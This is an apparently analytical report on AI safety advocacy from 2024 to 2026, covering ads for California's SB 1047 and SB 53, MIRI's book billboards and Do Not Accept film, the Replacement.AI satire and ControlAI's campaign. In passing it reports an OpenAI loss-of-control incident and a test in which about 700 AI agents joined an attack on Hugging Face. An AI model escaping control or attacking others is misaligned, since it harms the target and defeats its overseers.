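By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported on a poll in its favor. On September 15, the institute held a gathering in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly, where Sanders, Bannon and former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon appeared (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*).

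Bannon's path from the 2025 statement to the declaration and then to the assembly is good evidence that letters can help a group build a coalition, because the institute could go back to people who had already agreed to something for each new event. The effect on the senators is harder to establish. In the months before they spoke, whistleblowers had come forward from leading AI companies, OpenAI had suffered a loss-of-control incident, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for the option of a slowdown. Any of these could have influenced the senators, whether or not they had read the statement.

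## Advertising for California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of the month to sign or veto SB 1047, which both houses of the Legislature had passed. Supporters bought a full-page ad and an airplane banner urging him to sign, but he vetoed the bill on September 29. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a second bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Supporters apparently bought little or no advertising for SB 53.

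### The ads for SB 1047

The Future of Life Institute wrote its full-page ad as a note to Governor Newsom. The institute told him that the world looks to California for groundbreaking AI and that he could help make it safe. The note ended: "Protect the public. Protect innovation. Sign SB1047 today." The ad doesn't mention catastrophe, extinction or superintelligence, the subjects of the institute's open letters. It appeals to the governor's pride in a local industry, and "protect innovation" answers the opponents' main objection.

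The newspaper, date and price are unknown. Newsom couldn't sign the bill until the legislature passed it, so the ad most likely ran between late August and the veto. The ad takes a side on a named bill, so the institute probably had to count its cost as lobbying. The ad has a web address at the bottom for the institute's material on AI safety. This is apparently the page that the institute announced as new in its newsletter after the veto, *On SB 1047, Gov. Newsom Caves to Big Tech*.

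On September 9, Economic Security California Action, one of SB 1047's three sponsors, had an airplane circle the Capitol and Interstate 80 from 4 to 7 p.m. with a banner that read "GOV NEWSOM: SIGN SB 1047 INTO LAW TODAY". In the press release, *SB 1047 Takes Flight!* (2024), the group's director, Teri Olle, said AI safety was "too important to go unnoticed". The group offered reporters interviews and photographs of the flight, so it was also hoping for press coverage. It did not publish what the flight cost.

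The sponsors also tried to recruit online creators. About two weeks before the deadline, on a page titled *Help spread the word!*, they asked influencers to record a video, as short as thirty seconds, calling on Newsom to sign, then post it and tell other influencers about the campaign. The sponsors offered talking points, a draft script and feedback on the video, but the page doesn't mention payment. Unless they paid some creators privately, the videos were volunteer work rather than paid media. The number of creators who took part is unknown.

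### Why the ads addressed the governor

Newsom had given supporters reason to think he could still be persuaded. In mid-September he told the Los Angeles Times that he had not made up his mind, and that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was" (*Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign*, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that he had also expressed concern about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers, while on stage with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce.

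An ad aimed at the governor doesn't need many impressions, so its cost per thousand impressions (CPM) hardly matters. The group only needs him, or someone who briefs him, to see it before the deadline to sign or veto the bill. A letter would reach the same office for much less money, but other people also see a newspaper ad or an airplane banner, and the governor knows they have seen it, which makes a veto a little more awkward. The banner probably added less of this pressure than the newspaper ad, since few drivers on Interstate 80 would have known what SB 1047 was.

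Concentrating on one office also made a modest public response more noticeable. Before the Assembly's final vote, Accountable Tech (2024), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, urged Californians to phone their own Assembly members. It counted hundreds of emails and dozens of calls. These could have been spread across as many as 80 offices, whereas in September all the calls went to the governor.

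Other supporters tailored their appeals to Newsom personally. ParentsTogether Action (2024) began its letter with "As a parent yourself". NAVA Voices (2024), a voice actors' association, published a letter praising his record on women's rights and the climate before asking for his signature. A Change.org petition, *Governor Newsom*, cited his leadership on marriage equality and gun control. When announcing the flight, Olle suggested that Newsom could "cement his legacy" by signing.

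### Calls, signatures and the Hollywood letter

Accountable Tech collected over 7,300 signatures on a petition to Newsom. The group called it a "global petition", so an unknown share of the signers could not vote in California. By its own count, the group also prompted more than 550 emails and nearly 100 calls to the governor just before the veto. The Change.org petition, created on September 6, had 154 signatures.

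The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, gave a much larger figure for calls. They said in their joint statement on the veto that over 4,000 supporters had called the governor's office in September. That is about 200 each working day, enough for staff to notice. But the sponsors did not explain how they had counted, and the governor's office has not confirmed the number. If the figure is right, Accountable Tech's calls made up only about one in forty of the total, so most callers must have responded to other appeals or acted on their own.

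Nothing connects these responses to the two paid ads. The banner had no phone number or web address, and the newspaper ad gave only the institute's own web page. The institute had also asked its more than 43,000 newsletter subscribers to act in the last weeks before the decision. Emails to existing supporters are a more likely source of calls than a banner, because the reader can respond at once.

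The most prominent appeal came from Hollywood on September 24, when more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians sent a letter asking Newsom to sign the bill. They included J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes, Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill and Pedro Pascal. "We voted for you," they wrote, adding that they wanted to go on believing he would stand up for more than "a few Silicon Valley giants". Many were prominent Democrats from California, and Mark Ruffalo had supported Newsom against the 2021 recall. Such people can choose whether to help a politician in later campaigns, so their letter implied a political risk in refusing that the institute's ad did not. The letter also drew news coverage, and some of the actors posted their own appeals online, according to The Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill* (2024).

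Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center and a critic of the bill, thought this alliance was a mistake. In a passage quoted on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. He thought they knew little about catastrophic risk and would support anything that hurt AI. He feared that the AI safety movement would become a general campaign against technology. Alexander thought some of the actors were more committed than Ball suggested, citing Joseph Gordon-Levitt's long interest in effective altruism, the movement from which many AI safety groups came. The letter concerns "grave threats from AI". The signatories thanked Newsom for new laws protecting performers' likenesses, then told him that SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone".

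On August 7, 2024, while the legislature was still considering SB 1047, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell wrote to California's leaders, calling the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". By the time of the veto, the sponsors also listed more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, several large unions and over 180 artists among its supporters. Newsom therefore heard from well-known scientists, union leaders and film stars as well as from the people who had bought the ads, so it would have been difficult to credit the ads even if he had signed the bill.

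### The dispute over the polls

Both sides used polls to tell Newsom and the legislature what voters wanted, with very different results. In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute publicized a survey by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation. *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) reported that 59% of California voters supported the bill and 20% opposed it. According to the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), the question described safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, and mentioned supporters' fears of cyberattacks and biological weapons. It then gave opponents' concern that small and open-source developers would suffer most. Support was 71% among Democrats and 44% among Republicans.

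Just before the final votes, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll of likely voters in which more opposed the bill than supported it. The American Prospect reported that the chamber placed the result in Politico's California newsletter without at first publishing the full poll. Before answering, respondents read that some people say burdensome regulation like this might drive companies, investment and jobs out of the state. Alexander called the poll biased and parodied its question as asking whether people supported a "HORRIBLE BILL".

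In response, the AI Policy Institute's director, Daniel Colson, wrote a new set of poll questions with Ball, the critic from the Mercatus Center. The group published the results in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Who wrote the questions | Who answered | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce | California likely voters | 28% | 46% |
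| AI Policy Institute, July | California voters | 59% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball | California voters | 62% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute, on the bill as then written | California voters | 65% | 25% |

The joint poll is the most credible of the four because an opponent helped word it. Its result is close to the AI Policy Institute's own finding, so the institute's questions were probably much less slanted than the chamber's. The 34-point gap in support between the chamber's poll and the joint one also suggests that many respondents were forming an opinion as they read the question. Such voters may favor the bill when a pollster describes it and never think of it again, which would make the poll less useful as a warning to a governor.

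Supporters nonetheless used the most favorable figures in their appeals. The sponsors counted "77% of California voters" as part of their coalition, and their page for influencers claimed the support of 80% of Americans. The 80% figure matches a national survey of 1,136 voters that Economic Security California Action publicized in September. Most of those voters lived in other states and could not vote for or against Newsom.

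### The opposition to SB 1047

More than 150 organizations and individuals opposed the bill, outnumbering its supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers lengthy letters, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation bill* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce circulated a *Floor Alert* (2024) that called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and urged legislators to vote no. The trade group Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song that urged Newsom to "veto the chains that hold us down".

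Olle accused a few wealthy companies of running a "multi-million dollar campaign" against SB 1047. State records don't show whether this is true, because California requires employers of lobbyists to report their total spending each quarter but not what they spent on each bill (CalMatters, 2024). Google reported more than $10.7 million for the summer quarter, the largest quarterly total in a decade. Most of it went to advertising, but nearly $10 million went to two associations that ran television and social media ads against bills to make tech companies fund journalism. Google spent some of its money opposing SB 1047. If the associations used Google's payments only on the journalism bills, about $1 million was left for SB 1047 and everything else.

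Private access may have mattered more than any advertising. Alexander, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, points to Ron Conway, a technology investor who had given $200,000 to defend Newsom in the 2021 recall and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. This fits Newsom's remark about the last person on the call. But the sources had just lost and may have preferred to blame a donor rather than their own arguments or the bill's content.

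Mowshowitz considered whether Newsom vetoed the bill because he feared harm to the industry, because its lobbying succeeded, or to help his presidential ambitions. Mowshowitz rejected Newsom's stated reason, that the bill overlooked smaller models, because Newsom had recently worried about burdening small developers. While the bill was awaiting a decision, Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, had predicted a veto and told Pluribus News that Newsom regarded technology as a "crown jewel" of the state's economy. If Kovacevich was right, supporters were advertising to a governor who already leaned strongly against the bill.

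### How supporters campaigned for SB 53

No comparable purchase has come to light for SB 53. News coverage of the campaign doesn't mention advertising, and neither do the sponsors' announcements of the signing, including Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025). Reporters could have missed a small purchase, such as a few thousand dollars of digital ads listed in Meta's or Google's ad library or in a sponsor's lobbying report for the summer quarter. But supporters publicized the airplane in 2024 to get more attention, and they would probably have issued a press release for a similar stunt in 2025.

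Encode (2025) and 22 other groups asked Newsom in a public letter on September 24, 2025, to approve SB 53, which he signed five days later. Many of the signatories worked on children's online safety. The groups compared AI to social media, which they said governments had failed to regulate in time. StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California's AI bill* covered the letter.

The groups devoted most of the letter to a report that Newsom had commissioned from experts, matching four of its findings to parts of SB 53. Supporters could now tell Newsom that SB 53 carried out advice he had asked for, whereas in 2024 they had asked him to approve a bill he had publicly doubted.

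The advice came from a group Newsom had announced on the day of the veto, in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford led it with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Pelosi had cited her views when criticizing the bill. The group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended public information about companies' safety practices, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. It did not endorse a specific bill, as Wiener's office acknowledged in *What They Are Saying*. SB 53 followed the report's recommendations, which made it harder for Newsom to object to the bill's approach and for opponents to dismiss it as the work of activists.

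Lawmakers also weakened the bill. By early September it no longer included outside audits or liability for catastrophic harm, and lawmakers had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. According to the California Assembly analysis, they also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some incident reports to cases where harm had occurred. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*).

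Perhaps the most important difference between the two years is how involved the governor's office was. After the 2024 veto, Wiener complained that he would have welcomed Newsom's objections while there was still time to change the bill. In 2025 the governor's office helped revise the bill, so Newsom was already much more likely to approve it when it reached his desk.

Industry opposition had weakened too. In 2024 Anthropic had written only that the benefits of SB 1047 "likely outweigh its costs", but a year later it became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* suggested that the endorsement might help persuade Newsom to sign the bill. Other companies and trade groups still opposed it, but according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, they mostly took their complaints to Wiener's office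 and wrote fewer public opinion pieces than in 2024.

Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer in early September 2025 that he was about 75% confident Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of the month. This was nearly three weeks before the coalition's letter. After the 2024 veto, Ball had suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements. SB 53 contained the last two.

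### The American Innovators Network

The best-documented advertising in Sacramento that summer came from opponents of regulation. The American Innovators Network is a coalition of AI startups led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports, citing Meta's ad library, that the network spent over $50,000 on more than 90 ads about California politics in about three months.

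However, many of the ads had nothing to do with SB 53, and Lima-Strong did not identify any that named it. Over two dozen attacked AB 1064, a bill by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that would have restricted children's access to companion chatbots. The network warned that the bill would "hurt classrooms". Dozens more opposed another of Bauer-Kahan's AI bills, and several complained about "red tape" in general. TechNet, a trade group, spent roughly another $10,000 on ads against AB 1064.

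These sums are small compared with the $10.7 million Google spent in one quarter, and ads were only part of the effort. TechNet and Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2025, for these and many other bills. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, but as with SB 1047, so many people were lobbying him that the veto is weak evidence that the ads worked.

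### Comparing the two bills

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite two known ad purchases, thousands of calls and a letter from film stars in support of it. If supporters bought no ads for SB 53, its signing shows that a frontier AI bill can become law in California without advertising. We can't tell from these two outcomes how much an ad adds to a bill's chances.

Advocacy groups have more reason to advertise when they expect a close decision or a defeat. In 2024, supporters bought ads for SB 1047, which the governor had publicly doubted. In 2025, they had less need to advertise for SB 53, because it was a weaker bill and they had a report by the governor's own experts and an AI company on their side. These differences could explain the governor's decisions on both bills even if the ads had no effect, so the outcomes don't show that the ads hurt SB 1047.

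It is also hard to judge the advertising's effect from the legislature's votes. The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 and SB 53 by 57 to 7, while the Senate votes were 29 to 9 and 29 to 8. SB 1047 therefore already had comfortable majorities before the airplane flew. Its supporters lacked the governor's agreement, and in 2025 his office helped change the text of SB 53.

The concessions in SB 53 probably explain why Newsom signed it after vetoing SB 1047, either because they answered his own objections or because they made the bill less burdensome for his donors. Donor pressure alone does not satisfactorily explain the two decisions. Transformer reported that technology billionaires, including Conway, were funding Newsom's campaign to redraw congressional districts while SB 53 was moving toward his desk, and he still needed their money when he signed it.

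The ads for SB 1047 may have had a delayed effect. Wiener argued after the veto that the debate had "dramatically advanced" AI safety as an issue, and Newsom's decision to appoint experts on the day of the veto suggests he did not want to seem dismissive of it. Their report became the basis for SB 53. But the legislature's votes, the scientists' letter and the actors also kept his attention on the issue, and Newsom has not credited the ads. A daily log of calls to his office would at least show whether they rose after the ads ran on September 9, and former aides could say whether he ever saw the institute's ad.

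## Billboards and a film from MIRI and Replacement.AI

Supporters of SB 1047 ran ads asking California's governor to sign the bill. Three campaigns from 2025 and 2026 addressed the general public instead, and none promoted a bill. In 2025 MIRI advertised a book whose title predicts human extinction. Late that year, anonymous advertisers rented billboards for Replacement.AI, a fictitious company portrayed as glad to replace people. In November 2026 MIRI launched Do Not Accept, a film and website that appeal heavily to emotion. Viewers had only a few seconds to understand most of these ads, and for each campaign someone doubted that viewers would understand the message.

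### MIRI's ads for its book

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if any group builds artificial superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The title summarizes this argument, so people who glance at an ad for the book read its main claim even if they never buy it.

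MIRI chose this blunt tone beforehand. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, its communications manager wrote that several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and not to lose credibility by seeming weird. MIRI declined because it was "simply telling the truth as we know it". In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, an employee wrote that MIRI was "barely in the persuasion business at all" and feared that readers would mistake engaging writing for a sales pitch. That suspicion is hard to avoid in advertising because people expect advertisers to be selling something.

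MIRI asked the public to help design the ads through a competition that closed on August 10, 2025. It offered up to four prizes of $1,000 and possibly some of $200. Entrants could design for a San Francisco billboard, the Washington Metro or the New York subway. MIRI acknowledged that a good design was worth far more than $1,000 in book sales and described the prizes as a thank-you.

Several people who commented on the drafts worried that passers-by would not realize the ads were for a book. One thought some of the posters looked like marketing for a film or game that was only pretending to be serious. Another pointed out that the line "This is not a metaphor" would puzzle anyone who had never taken the title as a metaphor.

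One entrant and a MIRI employee who was helping to choose the ads also disagreed about urgency. The entrant wanted to hint that superintelligence may be close, arguing that people act only if they have a reason to act now. The employee replied that the book takes no strong position on timing, that every extra claim loses part of the audience, and that groups which sound too sure about dates will lose credibility if the dates pass. The entrant answered that 20 people who believed in both the danger and its urgency would be worth more than 100 who believed only in the danger. The employee was inclined to accept that trade but doubted that it was available.

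It is unclear which designs won or whether MIRI bought all the planned space. The book's *Media Kit* includes files for a "skyway" billboard in San Francisco and for ads in several sizes on the news site Semafor. The billboard file's name includes the date 07.08.25, which could mean July 8 or August 7. Both dates are before the competition closed, so the file probably doesn't show a winning entry.

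MIRI has not disclosed what the ads cost. A MIRI employee said in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that the organization does not publish exhaustive lists of its outputs and budget. In its year-end appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) expected to have spent about $7.1 million in 2025 on all its work, including salaries and research. The advertising could have been a small part of that. MIRI also said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than the book had earned.

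### Why the ads can't take credit for the sales

The book reached No. 7 on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, but the ads were only one part of the launch. Yudkowsky and Soares gave interviews on *The Ezra Klein Show*, Sam Harris's podcast and many other programs, and MIRI says these appearances drew millions of views. The *Guardian*, Bloomberg and other outlets discussed the book. Its endorsers included Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. MIRI also promoted it with a quotation from a retired general, Jack Shanahan, who said he was skeptical that AI would lead to extinction but took the proposals seriously.

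MIRI's existing supporters also bought and promoted the book. In a later newsletter, MIRI (2026) told them that without their help the book "might never have gotten on The New York Times bestseller list". A bestseller list ranks books by their sales in a single week, so a committed group buying at the same time can have an outsized effect. MIRI also used the newsletter to ask supporters to see *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI risk, on its opening weekend so that more theaters would show it.

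The locations of the ads make it even harder to tell whether they increased sales. San Francisco, Washington and New York have many people who work on AI, policy or the media and were likely to hear about the book anyway, so the ads might not explain any higher sales there. MIRI has published no comparison with sales in similar cities where it did not advertise, and at the end of 2025 it was still hoping to hire someone to measure which of its communications worked.

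MIRI does have some evidence about the book itself. It reported that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking, and its *Announcing* (2026) mentions a survey of views before and after Soares's talk about the book at Harvard. Neither is evidence about the billboard, which had only a sentence or two instead of the book's full argument. In 2026 MIRI tried to gain readers more directly by giving away 1,000 electronic copies.

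### Replacement.AI's billboards

The people behind Replacement.AI also chose an alarming message, but presented it as advertising from a fictional AI company. Gazetteer SF's *So funny we forgot to laugh* describes their two-sided billboard above a bar at Market and 16th Streets in San Francisco. It read "Our AI does your daughter’s homework. Reads her bedtime stories. Romances her. Deepfakes her." It ended with a line assuring parents that all this was "totally legal", followed by a winking face. The campaign also had billboards in Times Square.

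The homepage of the company's satirical website announced that humans were "no longer necessary" and that the company was getting rid of them. It listed pastimes for the "post-human future", including "machine worship" and "violent crime". The products included Humbert, a children's chatbot named after the child abuser who narrates Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Lolita*. According to Hoodline's *Castro Reels as 'Replacement.AI' Billboards Declare Humans 'No Longer Necessary'* (2025), the site also included genuine quotations from leading figures in AI. A fictitious founder called Dan had been posting on X since September in the style of a boastful entrepreneur.

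Visitors who explored the site eventually found a serious request to contact their representatives about "the issue of unsafe AI development", with an automatically completed form to help them do it. The Gazetteer's reporter was "kind of let down" that such an elaborate campaign led to a form letter. The organizers have not published how many messages people sent through the form. Its wording doesn't mention a particular bill, so under the Treasury's definition even a charity could probably have paid for the campaign without using its grassroots lobbying allowance.

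The billboard is about deepfakes and chatbots that flirt with children, which are harms that already exist, and the words "totally legal" suggest that lawmakers should prohibit them. The form refers more broadly to "unsafe AI development", which could mean almost anything from those products to superintelligence. A representative who received the message would learn that a constituent was worried about AI, but might not learn which law the constituent wanted.

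### Who paid, and who missed the joke

Nobody has publicly established who paid for the billboards. "Dan" and his team did not immediately answer the Gazetteer's requests for an interview. In December 2025 the television station KRON4 contacted the company through its website and spoke to a man who gave his name as Chase Hardin. He told the station "the punchline is obviously on humanity", according to Hoodline.

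Someone named Hardin also wrote the Future of Life Institute's press releases for its superintelligence statement and its Pro-Human AI Declaration. If this is the same person, the institute may have been involved in the campaign, but the spokesman's identity would not show who paid for it. The anonymity also makes the spending hard to look up, because lobbying reports and tax returns list it under the name of the organization that filed them.

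Some people took the company for a real one. The Gazetteer found a Reddit post that treated the billboard as a serious ad, and a commenter there complained that "Nobody recognizes this is satire." Hoodline, in a report written with AI assistance, wrote that many people online believed the pitch until others pointed out the exaggeration. It is unclear how common the misunderstanding was, because people who are angry or confused are more likely to post than people who are amused, and no one seems to have surveyed passers-by.

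The mistake was easy to make in San Francisco, where Artisan, a real AI company, had already advertised with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". The Gazetteer's reporter argued that AI companies use such billboards mostly to provoke the press, go viral and impress investors, and rarely to inform customers. When real companies advertise like this, people recognize a parody only if it is very extreme.

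The ad could still have worked on people who missed the joke. Someone who believed that a company was selling a chatbot to "romance" children might have been angrier at the AI industry than someone who got the joke, and more willing to write to a representative. But they first had to reach the website, and searches for the company's name mostly turned up photo-editing software and news about job losses, so anyone who didn't type in the web address could easily have given up. People who later learned that the company was invented might also have felt tricked, or concluded that the dangers were invented too.

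The satire drew a good deal of unpaid media attention. The influencer Matt Bernstein posted a photograph of the billboard, and several news outlets covered it. Many of the stories were at least partly about how strange AI advertising is, which was less useful to the campaign than stories about unsafe AI would have been.

### Do Not Accept

In November 2026, after debating it for some time, MIRI took a more openly emotional approach. The MIRI employee also acknowledged in *Communications in Hard Mode* that emotion could damage scientific respectability, because many intellectuals think people can't be impartial about anything they have feelings about. Still, the employee thought that although science should be dispassionate, a call for a global response probably could not be.

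For the film, MIRI hired Don't Panic, an advertising agency that often works for causes. Two months earlier the agency had made a billboard in London for Everyone's Invited, a group that collects young people's accounts of sexual abuse. The agency pinned up real school shirts of the kind that British pupils sign for one another on their last day, but young people had written testimony on these instead of farewells (Cowan, 2026, *A billboard of signed school leavers' shirts has appeared in London*). In both campaigns the agency changed the text on a familiar object.

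MIRI's campaign imitates the terms and conditions that people accept online without reading. Its website, *Do not accept*, lists what AI companies have supposedly "signed you up for". The first term is "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control." In the others, the visitor accepts that the companies do not understand how their AIs work, that they keep breaking their safety commitments, that this "will very likely kill everyone", and that nobody can stop because someone else might build it first. The reply "You don't have to accept this" appears under each term.

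The contract device connects a remote complaint to something people do every week. It also lets visitors object to the companies' conduct on grounds of consent, without first deciding how likely extinction is. But the contract is imaginary, so refusing it doesn't oblige any company to do anything.

MIRI supports some of the terms better than others, citing specific events that a reader can check for the first and third. For the first term, it describes an OpenAI test in which about 700 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For the third, it documents that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its safety measures fell behind, then dropped the promise in 2026.

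The evidence for the fourth term, that AI will very likely kill everyone, is weaker. MIRI cites the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, an opinion poll and a United Nations report on species extinction. The 2023 statement gives no probability of extinction, and neither statement establishes that it is "very likely", which is MIRI's own judgment.

Visitors who reject the terms add their name, email address and town to a petition that begins "Tell AI companies: we do not accept these terms," and can agree to receive updates. MIRI asks for much more on its own website, where it urges people to contact their representatives about an international pause and to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others will. The petition could give MIRI a list of people, sorted by place, whom it could later ask to take these harder steps. The number of signatures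 is unknown.

MIRI planned to show the film in cinemas and buy outdoor advertising in New York, according to a LessWrong contributor's summary of a trade article. The price, number of screenings and audience size are unknown. A year earlier, MIRI's middle projection for 2026 had included $1.2 million for outreach beyond staff costs. That gives a rough idea of what it could spend, but MIRI warned that its projections were very uncertain, and it may have raised or shifted money after AI became a bigger public issue.

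### The argument over the film

In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) welcomed MIRI's investment in advertising but doubted that its film would convince anyone new to the subject. rcc argued that an emotional appeal normally presents something bad, makes the viewer feel how bad it is, and then offers a way to prevent it. In MIRI's film, the bad thing is human extinction and the proposed action is to stop superintelligence, but nothing connects the two. A viewer can therefore be moved by the film and learn only that extinction would be terrible, which almost everyone already believes.

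A related complaint was that MIRI never defines superintelligence, even on its website. This matters more for the film than for the site, because none of the five terms uses the word. But rcc objected that viewers have to visit the site to hear the argument, and compared this to an ad that claims scientists are trying to kill you and gives a web address for the details, which few people would look up.

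Caleb Biddulph, another forum member, replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know from films such as *The Terminator* what it would mean for AI to kill off humanity, so they can supply the missing link themselves. He added that AI safety groups already offer many intellectual introductions, while a lot of people respond better if the emotion comes first and the arguments later. But rcc thought *The Terminator* was little help, because most people judge AI by bad customer-service chatbots and jokes about its errors, which seem to have nothing to do with killer robots.

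Events in the months before the launch support Biddulph's view on distrust. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, treated the reaction as far larger than the reaction to earlier warnings. People who followed that story needed less explanation from MIRI, but it is less certain that they were the people in the cinema.

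Defining superhuman AI may also matter. The majority who opposed it in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll had just read a definition, but MIRI's viewers aren't given one.

Seth Herd, another participant in the discussion, thought any advertising was better than none. Herd's reasoning was that when people see no ads about an issue, they infer that few others care about it, so even a bare reminder has some value. This is plausible for people who already worry about AI. For everyone else, it depends on whether they recognize what the film is about, which rcc doubted.

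About 14 hours after rcc's post appeared, forum readers had given it a score of 34 for quality but minus 14 for agreement, so they found the criticism worth reading but on balance thought it wrong. They are poor judges of this question, however, since almost all of them knew what superintelligence was before they saw the film.

The word has recently acquired a second meaning. In September 2026 an executive order directed US federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). By October a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force was meeting to discuss AI's risks to cybersecurity, biosecurity and other areas, Hashim and Irwin reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). Someone who knows the word from the government could think MIRI is attacking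 all AI, including the chatbot on their phone, or President Trump's policy.

Biddulph thought this unlikely, because people who don't follow AI news would not have heard of the new name, and "artificial superintelligence" is more or less self-explanatory. That may have been true in November 2026, only weeks after the order. The more often officials use the term, the more viewers will know it in the government's sense, and the confusion could spread to any campaign for a ban on superintelligence. One on-screen line saying that the film is about AI far more capable than any human, not today's chatbots, would prevent most of this confusion.

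## ControlAI's advertising and its campaign for a ban on superintelligence

ControlAI, which wants a ban on superintelligence, buys ads and sponsors videos to find supporters who will write to their own lawmakers. MIRI also wants a ban, but it asks people who see its film to sign a petition. ControlAI's staff also meet lawmakers and ask them to sign a statement. Americans have sent about 95% of the messages to lawmakers, but most of the politicians who signed the statement are British, and far more of them signed after a meeting than because of messages.

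### Why ControlAI advertises

In spring 2026, ControlAI set out its reasoning in a plan to spend $50 million a year. Miotti and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to a ban is that most politicians and voters have never heard that leading AI scientists fear AI could cause human extinction. They write that one frank conversation is often enough to win a person over.

Advertising is the first step in a process that ControlAI models on a sales funnel. People see the same message several times, in ads or videos, until they remember it. Some join the email list, and ControlAI asks them to contact their lawmakers through an online form. Lawmakers notice the messages, and ControlAI's staff brief them. Those who agree sign the statement, speak in public and press their government to negotiate a ban. ControlAI tries to measure each step so that employees can see whether a change of method has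 worked.

ControlAI counts a lawmaker's speech only if it is about extinction or preventing superintelligence, and considers it a failure if staff spend their time on job losses or autonomous weapons. This rule makes it harder for the group to mistake easier victories for progress, but none of its numbers measures whether a government is any closer to negotiating a ban.

Ignorance doesn't seem to be the only obstacle to ControlAI's campaign. About half of the British lawmakers it briefs don't sign its statement even after hearing its case, though some may agree but dislike signing statements. The public may also have other priorities. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people worry less about extinction from AI than about job losses and harm to human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning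 AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report. They may not have heard the argument about extinction, or they may have heard it and not believe it.

Miotti and colleagues expect little organized opposition because almost nobody wants to die. They contrast this with American campaigns over abortion, which cost roughly $400 million in 2024, and marijuana, which cost about $185 million. But people may oppose a ban because they think that extinction is unlikely, that companies can build superintelligence safely, or that a rival country would ignore the ban. AI companies have plenty of money to make those arguments.

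Warnings to governments could also backfire. A government that learns that AI may become more powerful than any nation might try to build it first, and fear of dangerous AI helped motivate the founders of OpenAI. Miotti and colleagues think countries' interests will align, because superintelligence would also kill the people of the country that built it. That prospect should deter a government that believes nobody could control superintelligence, but not one that believes only that it would be powerful.

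### What the ads and emails have produced

*ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) gave the campaign's results up to January 2026. The $50 million plan updated several of these results in the spring. In a May post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author collected more results to assess the British campaign.

| | January 2026 | Spring 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email subscribers | not given | 180,000 | over 200,000 |
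| People who had written to a lawmaker | over 30,000 | over 30,000 | not given |
| Messages they had sent | over 160,000 | over 200,000 | not given |
| British politicians who had signed | over 110 | 120 | 125 |

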